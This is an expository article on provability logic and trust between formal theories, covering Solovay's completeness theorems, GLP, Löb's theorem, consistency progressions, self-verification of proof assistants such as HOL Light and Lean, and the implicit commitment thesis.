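- Exactly one of the sentences S₀ to Sₙ is true. The function moves only along arrows, and in a finite model without loops it must eventually stop.
- If an arrow leads from i to j, then Sᵢ → ¬□¬Sⱼ. A provable sentence has infinitely many proofs, because one can always add redundant lines. So if PA proved ¬Sⱼ, h would come across such a proof while resting at i and would move to j.
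- If i is not 0, then Sᵢ implies that PA proves "h comes to rest at a world to which an arrow leads from i". The function can reach i only by finding a proof of ¬Sᵢ. PA can also check by calculation that h reached i, after which h must rest either there or further along the arrows.

The translation f turns each variable p into the sentence "h comes to rest at one of the worlds 1 to n where p is true". The second and third facts make □ behave in arithmetic as it does in the tree. For every world i from 1 to n and every part B of the formula A, PA proves Sᵢ → f(B) if B is true at i, and Sᵢ → ¬f(B) if B is false at i.

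Since A is false at world 1, PA proves S₁ → ¬f(A). If PA also proved f(A), it would prove ¬S₁. But h never leaves world 0. It moves to another world i only if PA proves ¬Sᵢ, and if it came to rest there, Sᵢ would be true and PA would have proved a falsehood. So S₀ is true, and by the second fact PA does not prove ¬S₁. Hence PA does not prove f(A).

Later proofs have replaced parts of this construction. Henk's *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL* uses models of PA as the worlds, which is closer to the rough picture above. The arrows represent strong interpretability, a technical relation between these models, and each finite model for GL has a counterpart in the resulting structure. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) treats the search for a proof of A as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If A has no proof, the refuter has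 a winning strategy in the form of a finite tree, and the paper embeds this tree in arithmetic in place of a possible-worlds model.

### What is true and what PA can prove

GL contains the laws of □ that PA can prove. The true laws form a larger logic, GLS, which Solovay described in the same work. Its axioms are all the theorems of GL and all formulas of the form □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Solovay's second theorem states that GLS proves A if and only if f(A) is true for every translation f.

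GLS can include □A → A without becoming inconsistent because it lacks necessitation. For instance, ¬□⊥ is a theorem of GLS, since PA is consistent. With necessitation, □¬□⊥ would also be a theorem, which means that PA proves its own consistency. But GLS proves ¬□¬□⊥, because □¬□⊥ implies □⊥ in GL and ¬□⊥ is a theorem of GLS.

A person who believes that PA is sound can therefore accept all of GLS while recognising that PA does not prove all of it. The difference comes entirely from reflection. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026), which calls GLS "S", states that GLS proves A if and only if GL proves that the formulas □B → B, one for each □B that occurs in A, together imply A. Each law in GLS thus needs only finitely many instances of reflection, and GLS is decidable because GL is.

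Intermediate degrees of trust also have their own logics. Suppose we add to PA its reflection principle only for sentences saying that some number has a property a computer can check. The laws this theory proves about provability in PA form a logic called D, which lies strictly between GL and GLS. D adds to GL the axiom ¬□⊥ and all formulas □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B). In 1989 Lev Beklemishev completed a classification of every logic that can arise when one theory proves laws about provability in another, and none of them lies strictly between D and GLS.

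### Machine-checked proofs

Saitou and Noguchi have checked both of Solovay's theorems in Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They finished the first theorem on 6 April 2025, seven months after finishing Gödel's two incompleteness theorems. None of the code for these three results came from AI. As far as they know, nobody had previously checked the arithmetical side of provability logic by machine. Maggesi and Perini Brogi had covered the modal side, including Segerberg's theorem, in *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022).

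Much of the difficulty lies in the derivability conditions, since proving them requires showing in Lean that a theory of arithmetic can itself prove statements about proofs. Saitou and Noguchi reasoned about an arbitrary model of that theory and used the completeness theorem for first-order logic to conclude that a derivation exists, so they did not have to write out formal derivations inside the theory.

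They later used the AI model Claude to help check Beklemishev's classification. A human chose the strategy and wrote the statements, and Claude filled in the proofs. Most of that work, along with a reorganisation of the existing code, took about three weeks. A few results are still unfinished, including the proof that D is the logic of the theory described above and a stronger form of Solovay's theorem in which one fixed translation works for every formula.

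In 1983, Valentini published a proof that anything provable in a certain proof system for GL can be proved without detours. Others believed the proof had a gap and offered replacements. According to Becker and Sierra Miranda, a machine-checked formalisation eventually showed that the original proof was correct.

### Fixed points

The sentences of Gödel, Henkin and Löb all come from the diagonal lemma. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that GL can describe such sentences without self-reference. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which every occurrence of p lies inside a □. Then there is a formula H, containing only variables of A(p) other than p, such that

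GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

H is a fixed point of A(p), and it is unique in the sense that GL proves that any two fixed points are equivalent. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a version for sentences constructed with the diagonal lemma. If PA proves that a sentence φ is equivalent to the translation of A(p) with φ in place of p, then PA also proves that φ is equivalent to the translation of H.

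When p occurs in A(p) only inside a single □, with no other □ nested within it, the fixed point is easy to calculate. Replacing the whole boxed part with ⊤ and simplifying gives a formula B. Substituting B for p in A(p) then gives the fixed point.

| A(p) | Result of the first step | Fixed point H | Sentence described |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬□p | ⊥ | ¬□⊥ | Gödel's: "I am not provable" |
| □p | ⊤ | □⊤, or simply ⊤ | Henkin's: "I am provable" |
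| □¬p | ⊤ | □¬⊤, or simply □⊥ | "I am refutable" |
| □p → q | q | □q → q | Löb's: "If I am provable, then q" |

Necessitation gives □⊤, which confirms the second row. The other three rows follow from the equivalence □(□q → q) ↔ □q. Its left-to-right half is Löb's axiom, and the other half holds because q implies □q → q. The last row requires □q → q to be equivalent to □(□q → q) → q, which we get by replacing □(□q → q) with □q. When q is ⊥, the equivalence becomes □¬□⊥ ↔ □⊥, which confirms the first and third rows.

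Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the theory's consistency statement, however one constructs it. Henkin's sentence is equivalent to ⊤, which again shows that it is a theorem. The sentence "I am refutable" is equivalent to the theory's inconsistency, so for a sound theory it is false, yet the theory cannot refute it. In the last row, ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, the instance of reflection that Löb's theorem assumes, which is why ψ was so useful in the proof.

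Without the requirement that p occur only inside □, a formula can have many fixed points or none. Every sentence is a fixed point of the formula p, just as "This sentence is true" could be either true or false. The formula ¬p has no fixed point, as in the liar paradox.

The theorem also covers formulas with many boxes and systems of several formulas that refer to one another, and efficient algorithms exist for the general case. *Solovay's theorems of arithmetical adequacy for GL* points out that the results of such calculations carry over to arithmetic. These results later make it possible to compute what happens when programs defined by modal formulas reason about each other.

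### Adding quantifiers

GL's variables stand for whole sentences, so GL cannot express principles that quantify over numbers. One such principle, ∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x), is false for some A, because PA can prove A of each number separately without proving that A holds of every number. For example, PA proves of each number that it does not code a proof of ⊥, but does not prove that no number codes one.

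V. A. Vardanyan showed in 1986 that no version of GL settles which laws with quantifiers PA can prove. No program can list the formulas whose translations PA always proves, so no computer-checkable set of axioms could generate them. This is stronger than undecidability, since a program can list all the theorems of an ordinary undecidable theory. Albert Visser and Maartje de Jonge extended Vardanyan's result in 2006 to a wide range of other theories. Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten have since found a decidable fragment that satisfies a version of Solovay's theorem, but its only connectives are "and", ◇ and "for all".

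### Stronger notions of provability

Giorgi Japaridze extended GL in another direction in the 1980s. His logic GLP has infinitely many boxes, □₀, □₁, □₂ and so on, each stronger than the one before. □₀ stands for provability in PA, and □₁ for provability in a larger theory that adds the axiom ∀x F(x) whenever PA proves F(n) for every number n. Repeating this step gives □₂ and the later boxes. No computer can check the axioms of these larger theories, because accepting a new axiom requires infinitely many proofs.

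Each box obeys the laws of GL. Two further kinds of axiom connect them, where m is less than n:

- □ₘA → □ₙA, so that stronger notions keep whatever weaker ones prove,
- ◇ₘA → □ₙ◇ₘA, so that if A is consistent in a weaker sense, a stronger notion proves that it is.

For example, PA proves for each number n that n does not code a proof of ⊥. The theory behind □₁ therefore has Con(PA) as an axiom, as the second principle requires when A is ⊤.

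GLP is decidable and has the same complexity as GL, and Japaridze proved a counterpart of Solovay's theorem for it. Its possible-worlds models are less satisfactory, because the two axioms linking □₀ and □₁ would require any world reached by a □₁ arrow to have a □₀ arrow to itself, which GL rules out. A model satisfying all of GLP could therefore have no □₁ arrows, so □₁⊥ would be true in it, although GLP does not prove □₁⊥. Researchers instead use topological models or models of weaker logics. Beklemishev has used GLP to measure the strength of arithmetical theories.

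For every A, GLP also proves □₁(□₀A → A). If □₀A is true, then □₁A is true, so the implication is □₁-provable because its conclusion is. If □₀A is false, ¬A is consistent with PA. By the second axiom, it is then □₁-provable that PA does not prove A, so the implication is □₁-provable too. Every instance of reflection for □₀ is therefore □₁-provable. But □₁ also obeys Löb's axiom, so □₁A → A is □₁-provable only when A is.

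## What a theory can prove about a stronger theory

In GLP, reflection for a weaker notion of provability is provable in the stronger ones. A reasoner who wants to rely on someone with more axioms needs trust in the other direction, from a theory T to a stronger theory U. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if U proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ, so the reasoner learns nothing new by trusting U.

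### Why T cannot trust a stronger theory

Suppose U extends T and T can prove this, so that T ⊢ □_T φ → □_U φ for every φ. This is normally the case. If U's axioms are T's axioms plus some others, every proof in T is also a proof in U, and T can prove that it is. Now suppose T also trusts U about some particular φ.

1. T ⊢ □_U φ → φ, by assumption.
2. T ⊢ □_T φ → □_U φ, because U extends T.
3. T ⊢ □_T φ → φ, from lines 1 and 2.
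4. T ⊢ φ, by Löb's theorem.

T can prove "if U proves φ, then φ" only for sentences φ that T already proves. If T could prove it for every sentence, T would prove ⊥. This holds whether or not U is sound, and however much stronger than T it is.

Suppose the mathematician with the proof checker works in PA and her checker accepts proofs in ZFC. When it reports a ZFC-proof of φ, she learns that □_ZFC φ is true, but PA cannot in general infer φ from this.

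A theory can often prove that a weaker theory is sound. For example, ZFC can define truth for sentences of arithmetic and prove, by induction on the length of proofs, that everything PA proves is true. But if each theory in a chain proves the next one sound, no theory in the chain can provably extend the one before it, which is a problem for agents that build successors.

### PA and PA+1

With □ for provability in PA, the extra axiom of PA+1 is ¬□⊥. A proof in PA+1 can carry this axiom along as a hypothesis, so PA+1 proves φ exactly when PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ. PA can verify this conversion. In PA, then, "PA+1 proves φ" is equivalent to

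□(¬□⊥ → φ),

and GL can do the rest.

Let φ be ¬□⊥. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥ is a tautology, so necessitation gives □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥). PA therefore proves that PA+1 proves Con(PA). To conclude that PA is consistent, PA would need the implication

□(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥) → ¬□⊥.

Since its antecedent is a theorem, the implication is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove if it is consistent.

This is less strange than it sounds, because the proof in PA+1 only cites an axiom. PA can prove just as easily that PA + ¬Con(PA) proves ¬Con(PA). Both theories are stronger than PA, so believing whatever a stronger theory proves would lead to a contradiction.

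Even assuming that PA is consistent, PA cannot prove Con(PA+1), which is ¬□□⊥. In the earlier model with arrows from a to b, from b to c and from a to c, □⊥ is true at c and false at b, while □□⊥ is true at b. The formula ¬□⊥ → ¬□□⊥ is therefore false at b, so by Solovay's theorem PA does not prove it.

### How much trust a consistency statement buys

If T cannot prove that U is consistent, Con(U) can still be added to T as an axiom. The extended theory can then prove all of U's Π₁ theorems, which are those of the form "every number passes this check", where the check is a calculation that always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π₁ sentence, and so is Con(U).

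To see why consistency is enough, suppose that U proves a false Π₁ sentence. Then some number n fails the check. U also proves by calculation that n fails, so U is inconsistent. T can formalise this argument as long as U contains basic arithmetic. T with the axiom Con(U) therefore proves □_U π → π for every Π₁ sentence π.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies the argument to software. "This program never does anything forbidden, on any input, after any number of steps" is a Π₁ sentence, so if a consistent theory proves it, it is true of the program as modelled. No list of passed tests could establish this. The proof still depends on the theory's consistency, which is itself an unproved Π₁ sentence, but the same assumption serves for every program, and logicians have studied it for a century.

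The guarantee does not extend even to sentences of the form "some number passes this check". The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent but proves a false sentence of this form, ¬Con(PA). Similarly, PA+1 cannot prove that every sentence of this form provable in PA is true. For the sentence "PA is inconsistent", it would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥. With its axiom ¬□⊥, it could then derive ¬□□⊥, which is its own consistency statement.

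Many famous conjectures also fall outside the class. P ≠ NP is the claim that for every program with a polynomial time limit, there is an input on which it fails. The twin prime conjecture is the claim that for every number, there is a larger pair of primes that differ by 2.

In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) imagine a mathematician who receives a proof of the twin prime conjecture in the proof assistant Lean. She accepts ZFC and the existence of infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Earlier work had shown that Lean's theory is consistent if and only if this set theory is. This result alone does not entitle her to believe the conjecture, since ZFC is also consistent if and only if ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is, and a proof in the second theory would persuade nobody. Bresolin and Mamino show the stronger result that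 Lean's theory and her set theory prove exactly the same sentences about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers. She can therefore believe the conjecture, because the set theory she already accepts proves it too.

### Finite parts of PA

PA can prove each instance of soundness for some theories that do not extend it, including every finite part of itself. If F is a finite set of PA's axioms, PA proves □_F φ → φ for every sentence φ.

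The proof avoids the obstacle of Tarski's theorem by limiting the complexity of the sentences involved. For each n, a formula defines truth for sentences with at most n alternations between "for every" and "there is". The axioms in F and the sentence φ fall within some such limit, but a proof of φ from F might use more complicated formulas. By Gentzen's cut-elimination theorem, which PA can prove, any such proof can be replaced with a longer one that stays within the limit. PA can then show by induction that every line of the new proof is true, including the last line, φ.

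This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because F, like any finite set of PA's theorems, does not prove everything that PA proves. If it did, it would prove Con(F), because PA does, and by Gödel's second theorem F would be inconsistent.

PA proves "for every n, PA proves that the first n axioms of PA are consistent". But it cannot conclude from this that for every n the first n axioms are consistent. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms, that conclusion would amount to Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent.

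Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler case of the same gap. Let φ(n) mean that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T. Then T proves "for every n, T proves φ(n)". If n does not code such a proof, T proves φ(n) by calculation. If n does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). But "for every n, φ(n)" is Con(T), which T cannot prove if it is consistent.

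### Relative consistency

A theory that cannot prove another theory consistent may still prove a conditional result of the form "if this theory is consistent, then so is that one". Dowek and Miquel (2023), in *Relative normalization*, describe such results as the natural thing to try when Gödel's theorem rules out an unconditional proof. The usual method is to show how to convert any contradiction in the second theory into a contradiction in the first. The conversion only rearranges finite strings of symbols, so a very weak theory can often verify that it works. For example, Gödel proved in the 1930s that if set theory without the axiom of choice is consistent, it remains consistent when the axiom is added.

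PA proves Con(PA) → Con(PA + ¬Con(PA)), which says that if PA is consistent, so is the stronger theory PA + ¬Con(PA). This is the formalised second incompleteness theorem. The stronger theory is unsound because its added axiom, ¬Con(PA), is false, so a relative consistency proof can justify trusting that a theory is consistent without justifying trust in its theorems.

Logicians also use these conditionals to rank theories. One theory is at least as strong as another if a suitable base theory proves that the consistency of the first implies the consistency of the second (Walsh 2021, *On the hierarchy of natural theories*). Some artificial theories cannot be compared in this way, and others form infinite sequences in which each theory is weaker than the one before. But among the natural theories, the ones mathematicians use, from fragments of arithmetic to extensions of set theory, any two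 appear to be comparable and no such infinite sequence appears to exist. Nobody has proved that this must hold, partly because "natural" has no precise definition.

### Conservation theorems

A stronger theory U is conservative over T for a class of sentences if T already proves every sentence in the class that U proves. U may then have more convenient concepts and shorter proofs, but it has no new theorems in that class.

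A well-known example involves primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), the usual benchmark of finitary reasoning. The theory WKL₀ covers infinite sets of numbers as well as numbers. It includes the axiom that every infinite tree of sequences of 0s and 1s has an infinite branch, and it proves much of ordinary analysis, such as the theorem that a continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum. Harvey Friedman showed in the 1970s that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for sentences of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check". Any such sentence provable in WKL₀ also has a finitary proof, though that proof may be enormously longer.

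PA has a similar extension, ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers defined by arithmetical formulas. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) includes a short proof that ACA₀ is conservative over PA for all sentences of arithmetic. Any structure that satisfies PA's axioms can be made to satisfy ACA₀ by adding as "sets" all the collections that arithmetical formulas define in it. This doesn't change which sentences about numbers are true in the structure. So if ACA₀ proves a sentence of arithmetic, that sentence is true in every structure that satisfies PA, and by the completeness theorem PA proves it.

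Conservation is useful when an actual proof in U is available, because it can be translated into a proof in T. A report that a proof exists is not enough. PA proves that ACA₀ is conservative over PA, so it proves □_ACA₀ φ → □_PA φ for every sentence φ of arithmetic. But getting from □_PA φ to φ requires the reflection principle for PA.

### Gentzen's proof that PA is consistent

The argument against trusting a stronger theory assumes that that theory extends the one used to assess it. Gentzen's 1936 proof of Con(PA) avoids this assumption. In modern form, the proof uses PRA and a principle of induction along the ordinals.

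Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The ordinal ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω+1 and, much later, ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The ordinal ε₀ is the smallest ordinal greater than all of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Every ordinal below ε₀ has a finite name built from 0 and ω by addition and exponentiation, and a computer can determine which of two names stands for the larger ordinal. Every strictly decreasing sequence of ordinals stops after finitely many steps, even though infinitely many ordinals lie below ω.

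Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to each proof in PA. He then showed how to turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. Repeating this would produce an endless descent below ε₀, which the induction principle rules out.

The theory that carries out this argument is neither stronger nor weaker than PA. It proves Con(PA), which PA cannot, but it lacks PA's induction axioms for formulas with quantifiers, so it does not prove everything PA proves. PA can prove induction up to each particular ordinal below ε₀, but not up to ε₀ itself. According to Walsh, almost everyone accepts the other steps of the proof as finitary, so doubts about the proof are doubts about induction up to ε₀.

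### Adding consistency again and again

Someone who believes that PA is sound can move to PA+1, then to PA+2, and so on. In 1939 Alan Turing asked what happens if this never stops. The theory at stage ω contains all the theories at finite stages. Stage ω+1 adds the statement that the theory at stage ω is consistent, and the process continues through larger ordinals.

Writing that consistency statement requires a program that lists the axioms of the theory at stage ω. The statement refers to the program, so two programs that list the same axioms can give different consistency statements. Each stage therefore depends on both the ordinal and the notation for it, which includes such programs.

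*Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings* (2024) states Turing's theorem that for every true Π₁ sentence φ, some notation for ω+1 gives a theory that proves φ. The usual proof shows why the theorem doesn't give us a way to settle whether an arbitrary Π₁ sentence is true by adding consistency statements alone.

Let φ be "every number passes this check". We need a program p that lists the stages below ω.

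1. At step n, p normally outputs stage n. But if some number up to n has failed the check, p instead outputs the stage immediately after its own, the one whose axioms include the consistency of the theory that p describes. A program can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a sentence can.
2. Suppose that φ is false. Then p eventually outputs that later stage, so the theory that p describes contains its own consistency statement. By Gödel's second theorem, it is inconsistent.
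3. PA can carry out step 2, so PA proves that if the theory described by p is consistent, then φ is true.
4. The next stage has this consistency statement as an axiom, so it proves φ.

If φ is true, p never finds a number that fails the check, so it lists stages 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is a correct notation for ω. If φ is false, p is not a notation for any ordinal. So to know that adding the consistency statement is safe, one must already know that φ is true. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". No single notation could work for every φ, because a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list never proves all true Π₁ sentences.

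Turing also considered adding the reflection principle at each stage instead of consistency, and he conjectured that this would eventually prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but showed that it holds for a stronger principle called uniform reflection. This consists of all sentences

for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x).

Uniform reflection supplies the step from "for every n, T proves φ(n)" to "for every n, φ(n)", which T lacks in Weaver's example. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Feferman's construction needs ordinals no larger than ω^(ω^(ω+1)). They also find exact bounds for a version that uses any computable ordering instead of Turing's notations. For example, a true sentence with three alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for every", needs an ordering of length at most ω+1, and one with five blocks needs at most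 ω²+1.

Their new proof of Feferman's theorem has three steps.

1. For any sentence φ of arithmetic, there is a computable ordering L such that ACA₀ proves "φ is true if and only if L has no endless descent".
2. By a conservation theorem like the one above, PA with induction along L therefore proves φ.
3. Repeating uniform reflection along L, with one extra step at the end, proves induction along L. The proof uses Löb's theorem as a tool. To show that PA proves the required statement θ, it is enough to show that PA proves □θ → θ.

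None of these steps depends on φ being true. If φ is false, they still produce an ordering, but it has an endless descent, and the resulting theory proves φ anyway. Using the method therefore requires knowing whether the ordering has an endless descent, and for these orderings that is as hard as deciding φ.

Restricting the process to familiar notations, such as the standard one for ε₀, avoids these tricks. The restricted process no longer proves every truth, but it gives a useful measure of a theory's strength. Walsh reports that adding consistency statements ε₀ times to a weak base theory gives the same Π₁ theorems as PA, and adding them ε₀·2 times gives those of PA+1.

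The choice of notation matters for Gentzen's method as well. Kreisel showed that for any ordinary consistent theory, induction along some contrived notation for ω is enough to prove the theory consistent. Gentzen's proof is informative because people can understand the standard notation for ε₀ without first knowing that PA is consistent.

### Proof assistants that check themselves

Developers of proof assistants face these limits when they try to verify their own software. HOL Light is a proof assistant that relies on about 400 lines of code to check every inference. Harrison's *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006) describes a verification of its core, carried out in HOL Light itself.

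Its logic, HOL, deals with individuals, truth values, functions between them, functions of those functions and so on. An axiom of infinity says that there are infinitely many individuals. Harrison proved two results:

- HOL proves the consistency of HOL without the axiom of infinity,
- HOL with an added axiom, called I, proves the consistency of full HOL.

Without the axiom of infinity, a model needs only one individual. Each level of the hierarchy is then finite, so any infinite set is large enough to hold them all. With the axiom, a model must contain the natural numbers, all sets of natural numbers, all sets of those sets and so on, and HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough. Axiom I provides such a set. This goes beyond HOL but is uncontroversial, because ordinary set theory proves that such a set exists.

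Benzmüller and Kirchner (2026), in *HOL in HOL*, found the same division for a closely related logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, and examined where the dividing line falls. An endless list of sentences, "there are at least 2 individuals", "there are at least 3 individuals" and so on, can express that there are infinitely many individuals. Isabelle/HOL proves this list consistent without any added axiom, because a contradiction would use only finitely many of the sentences, and a finite model satisfies those. The usual axiom of infinity is a single sentence with no finite model. Isabelle/HOL can prove that the axiom implies every sentence on the list and that the list does not imply the axiom, but Benzmüller and Kirchner had to add a universe of sets to prove the axiom consistent.

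Proof assistants based on type theory have the same problem. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) notes that one can only hope to prove the consistency of Coq's theory with n universes, or levels of types, in a theory with n+1. The project has produced a verified version of the type checker, the part of Coq that checks proofs. According to *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023), the verification assumes that computations in the theory always terminate, an assumption that implies the theory's consistency.

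*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a checker for Lean written in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and takes 20% to 50% longer than the original checker. Carneiro did not expect to prove in Lean that the checker always terminates, since such results usually imply consistency. Lean's theory is also known to allow computations that never end, so the checker gives up after a fixed number of nested steps. The long-term aim is to verify the checker against a formal description of Lean's theory and to prove that theory consistent relative to ZFC with inaccessible cardinals.

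*A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) objects that most consistency proofs "more or less assume the desired conclusion", because they need a stronger theory. It adds that the main concern should be whether a program correctly implements the rules of its logic, and that Gödel's theorems have no bearing on this. Harrison defends his work partly on the same grounds. Almost all the bugs in HOL systems had come from mistakes in renaming variables, and these produce contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity, so verifying the weaker logic, without that axiom, covers them. A bug in HOL Light could in principle have allowed a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought this unlikely, and pointed out that Isabelle/HOL, whose code is organised quite differently, can check the same proofs.

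Recent failures in Lean have been of this practical kind. Kang and Kim stress that the soundness of a theory and the soundness of the program that checks its proofs do not imply each other. Within one week in July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two bugs that let a malicious program get a proof of a contradiction accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Ramana Kumar found the second, which an independent checker called nanoda did not share. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that even two checkers may not be enough. Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the bug in Lean and an unrelated one in nanoda.

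## Accepting a theory whose consistency one cannot prove

Harrison needed an axiom beyond HOL to prove HOL consistent, and mathematicians likewise need assumptions beyond PA to prove PA consistent. Most mathematicians who work in PA believe that it is consistent, and most believed this before seeing any proof. Philosophers and logicians disagree about what justifies this belief.

### The implicit commitment thesis

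One common answer is that belief in PA's consistency comes with accepting PA. According to the implicit commitment thesis, accepting a theory T commits one to its reflection principle, □φ → φ for every φ, and therefore to its consistency. The commitment is implicit because T's axioms do not entail every instance of this principle. *On Reflection* (Horsten, 2021) quotes a strong version of the thesis from Solomon Feferman, for whom reflection reveals what one "ought to accept, on the same fundamental grounds" as T itself.

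The most direct argument for the thesis uses the notion of truth.

1. Someone who accepts T's axioms accepts that they are true.
2. The rules of inference lead from truths only to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, everything T proves is true.
4. So if T proves φ, then φ.

Arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so the third step needs a new truth predicate and axioms governing it. Brauer (2022, *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis*) points out that a person who accepts those axioms can prove the reflection principle. Her commitment is then explicit and comes from T together with a theory of truth.

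Brauer's own argument replaces truth with mathematical certainty, which means having no mathematical grounds for doubt. It has two premises:

- it is certain that if T's axioms hold and φ is provable from them, then φ holds,
- if an implication and its antecedent are both certain, so is its consequent.

If T's axioms are certain, so is □φ → φ. Brauer also requires the person to grasp the axioms under a description she recognises as covering sentences she accepts.

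For a theory with finitely many axioms, "the axioms hold" is their conjunction. PA has infinitely many, and the claim that all of them hold generalises over sentences, which is usually done with a truth predicate. Brauer regards talk of sentences "holding" as a dispensable aid, but it is hard to see how to state the first premise for PA without something like it. He also doubts that the argument extends to theories we believe with less than certainty.

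Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, derive a stronger conclusion from two principles about commitment:

- Invariance: if a simple procedure provably turns every proof in T′ into a proof in T, then accepting T brings all the commitments of T′.
- Axiomatic reflection: if a weak theory of syntax proves that φ(n) is an axiom of T for every n, then accepting T commits one to "for every n, φ(n)".

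Together they yield uniform reflection, the principle that Feferman used in his progressions. The proof goes as follows.

1. Choose a formula φ(x). Let T′ be T with the extra axioms "if n codes a proof in T of φ(m), then φ(m)", for all numbers n and m.
2. T already proves each extra axiom. If n codes such a proof, T proves φ(m). If not, T refutes the antecedent by calculation. Invariance therefore applies.
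3. By axiomatic reflection, accepting T′ commits one to the general statement "for every m, if T proves φ(m), then φ(m)".
4. By invariance, accepting T does too.

Step 3 goes from proving every instance of a statement to proving the statement itself, which is the gap in Weaver's example. Axiomatic reflection permits this only when the instances are axioms, but step 1 turns theorems into axioms. Anyone who hesitates to generalise from theorems therefore has reason to hesitate here too.

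*Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment* (Halbach 2026) gives an example where this generalisation fails. It extends a theory of arithmetic with a new predicate P, the axioms P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on, and the axiom "something lacks P". The result is consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of the axioms. Uniform reflection implies that everything has P, which contradicts the last axiom. Halbach calls this kind of problem the overthinking objection, because someone who accepts a reasonable system may end up committed to every sentence.

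A defender can reply that nobody talking about the ordinary natural numbers should accept this theory, or PA + ¬Con(PA), which is also incompatible with its own reflection principle. That seems right, but it means reflection is safe only for theories that meet a stronger condition than consistency. Halbach does not restrict the thesis to sound theories, since a person must be able to tell whether a theory meets any such restriction.

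### Knowing without justifying

Horsten rejects Feferman's claim that people *ought* to accept the consistency of a theory they accept. He argues that they can come to *know* it without justifying it. He borrows the notion of entitlement from the philosopher Crispin Wright. In Wright's sense, a person is entitled to rely on a presupposition of her inquiry if she has no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions that are no more secure.

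Horsten imagines a mathematician who believes what PA proves and has never considered whether PA is consistent. She first notices that she is disposed to accept every axiom and every proof in PA. She then realises that if she derived a contradiction, her project would collapse. At that point she can either revise her commitment to PA or form the belief that PA is consistent. Horsten claims this only for consistency and leaves open whether a similar process leads to the stronger reflection principles.

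Halbach objects that soundness needs a proof, since logicians have made bad mistakes even in formulating logical calculi. In a logic exam, he would not accept Horsten's reasoning in place of an induction on the length of proofs. Halbach and Horsten may both be right, because the mathematician's trust in PA may be reasonable even though it would not reveal a badly stated rule.

### Positions that reject reflection

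Walter Dean argued in 2014 that some coherent positions justify accepting a theory and nothing stronger. He calls such theories epistemically stable. His first example is finitism as analysed by William Tait, who identified finitary reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA).

Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment of Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, explain that a finitist committed to uniform reflection for elementary arithmetic would have to accept all of PA, which goes far beyond PRA. Elementary arithmetic is a weak theory whose theorems the finitist accepts, and it has induction only for formulas with bounded quantifiers. Adding uniform reflection for it gives the full induction scheme of PA.

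Dean's second example is Daniel Isaacson's view that PA captures exactly the truths one can see from a grasp of the natural numbers alone. Uniform reflection for PA is equivalent to induction up to ε₀, so on Isaacson's view it goes beyond what one can see from that grasp alone.

Brauer replies that the finitist accepts each axiom of PRA separately but has no general concept of a function, and so cannot recognise PRA as a whole. The thesis, as he states it, therefore does not apply to her. This reply defends the thesis, but it implies that if the finitist heard only that PRA proves φ, she would have no general reason to believe φ. In Isaacson's case, Brauer concedes that a creature could perhaps accept PA without having the general concept of a proof, so he limits the thesis to those who have that concept.

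Nicolai and Piazza divide implicit commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts T is committed to a "semantic core", which includes the claim, stated with a new truth predicate, that T's axioms are true. Any further commitments depend on why the person accepts T. A finitist can accept the core because adding it to T yields no new theorems of arithmetic. For the same reason, the core cannot provide trust in T's proofs. If T with the core proved □φ → φ, then T would prove it too, and by Löb's theorem T would already prove φ.

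### What a consistency proof is worth

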